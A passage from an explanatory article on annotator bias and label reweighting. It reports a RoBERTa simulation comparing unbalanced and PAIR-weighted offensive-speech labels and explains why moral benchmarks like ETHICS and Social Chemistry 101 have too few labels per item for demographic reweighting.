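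The team trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on each dataset and compared its predicted probabilities with the share of original annotators who had called each tweet offensive. Training on the unbalanced data made these probabilities less accurate, especially when the two types differed more. With PAIR, the model did about as well as with representative data. A standard accuracy score based on yes-or-no predictions barely changed, for the same reason that a skewed sample can change a distance score without changing most majority labels.

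The results for hate speech were weaker. Only about 17% of the original labels called a tweet hate speech, and PAIR did not improve results across the full set of tweets, though it seemed to help with ambiguous ones, on which 40% to 60% of annotators had said "yes". PAIR would therefore help moral benchmarks that include contested cases more than those that keep only clear ones.

The simulation met the first condition by design, because annotators differed systematically only by type and the team knew everyone's type. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators vary more, that some give false information about themselves, and that weighting reduces bias only if the chosen traits are related to the labels. The study shows that weighting can work under favourable conditions, but not how well it would work with real crowdworkers.

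Copying labels adds no new opinions. If three of nine labels are each copied once, giving them a weight of 2, the adjusted dataset contains 12 labels, but by Kish's formula it carries about as much information as eight equally weighted labels.

### Benchmarks with three to five labels per item

Reweighting the human answers in an existing moral benchmark requires knowing the background of the person who gave each label. Neither ETHICS nor the public version of Social Chemistry 101 includes this information.

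Even with that information, three to five labels per item are too few. If 65% of annotators are graduates, 32% of items with three labels and 12% of items with five would have labels only from graduates or only from non-graduates. The problem is much worse for age. If 4% of annotators are 60 or over, as in the 2019 Mechanical Turk sample, about 82% of items with five labels would have none from that age group.

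When an item does have labels from every group, one or two people can still decide the result. Suppose three graduates accept an act and two non-graduates reject it. The raw acceptance rate is 60%. Weighting non-graduates to 60% of the total lowers it to 40% and reverses the majority label. If only one of the five annotators is over 60 and the researcher gives older people a third of the weight, that person's answer can move the item's acceptance rate by 33 percentage points.

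The researcher could instead combine many items, estimate how older annotators' answers differ overall, and apply that difference to every item, much as MRP does. This assumes that the difference is similar across the combined items. The estimate also depends on the number of older annotators, and very few people can produce thousands of labels. At the 4% rate, a team of 137 workers, as in Social Chemistry 101, would include five or six people aged 60 or over, and no statistical method can reliably estimate what older Americans think from the labels of so few people.

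Weighting also cannot restore the items that the ETHICS team discarded because its annotators disagreed. Researchers would need those items and new answers to them from other people.
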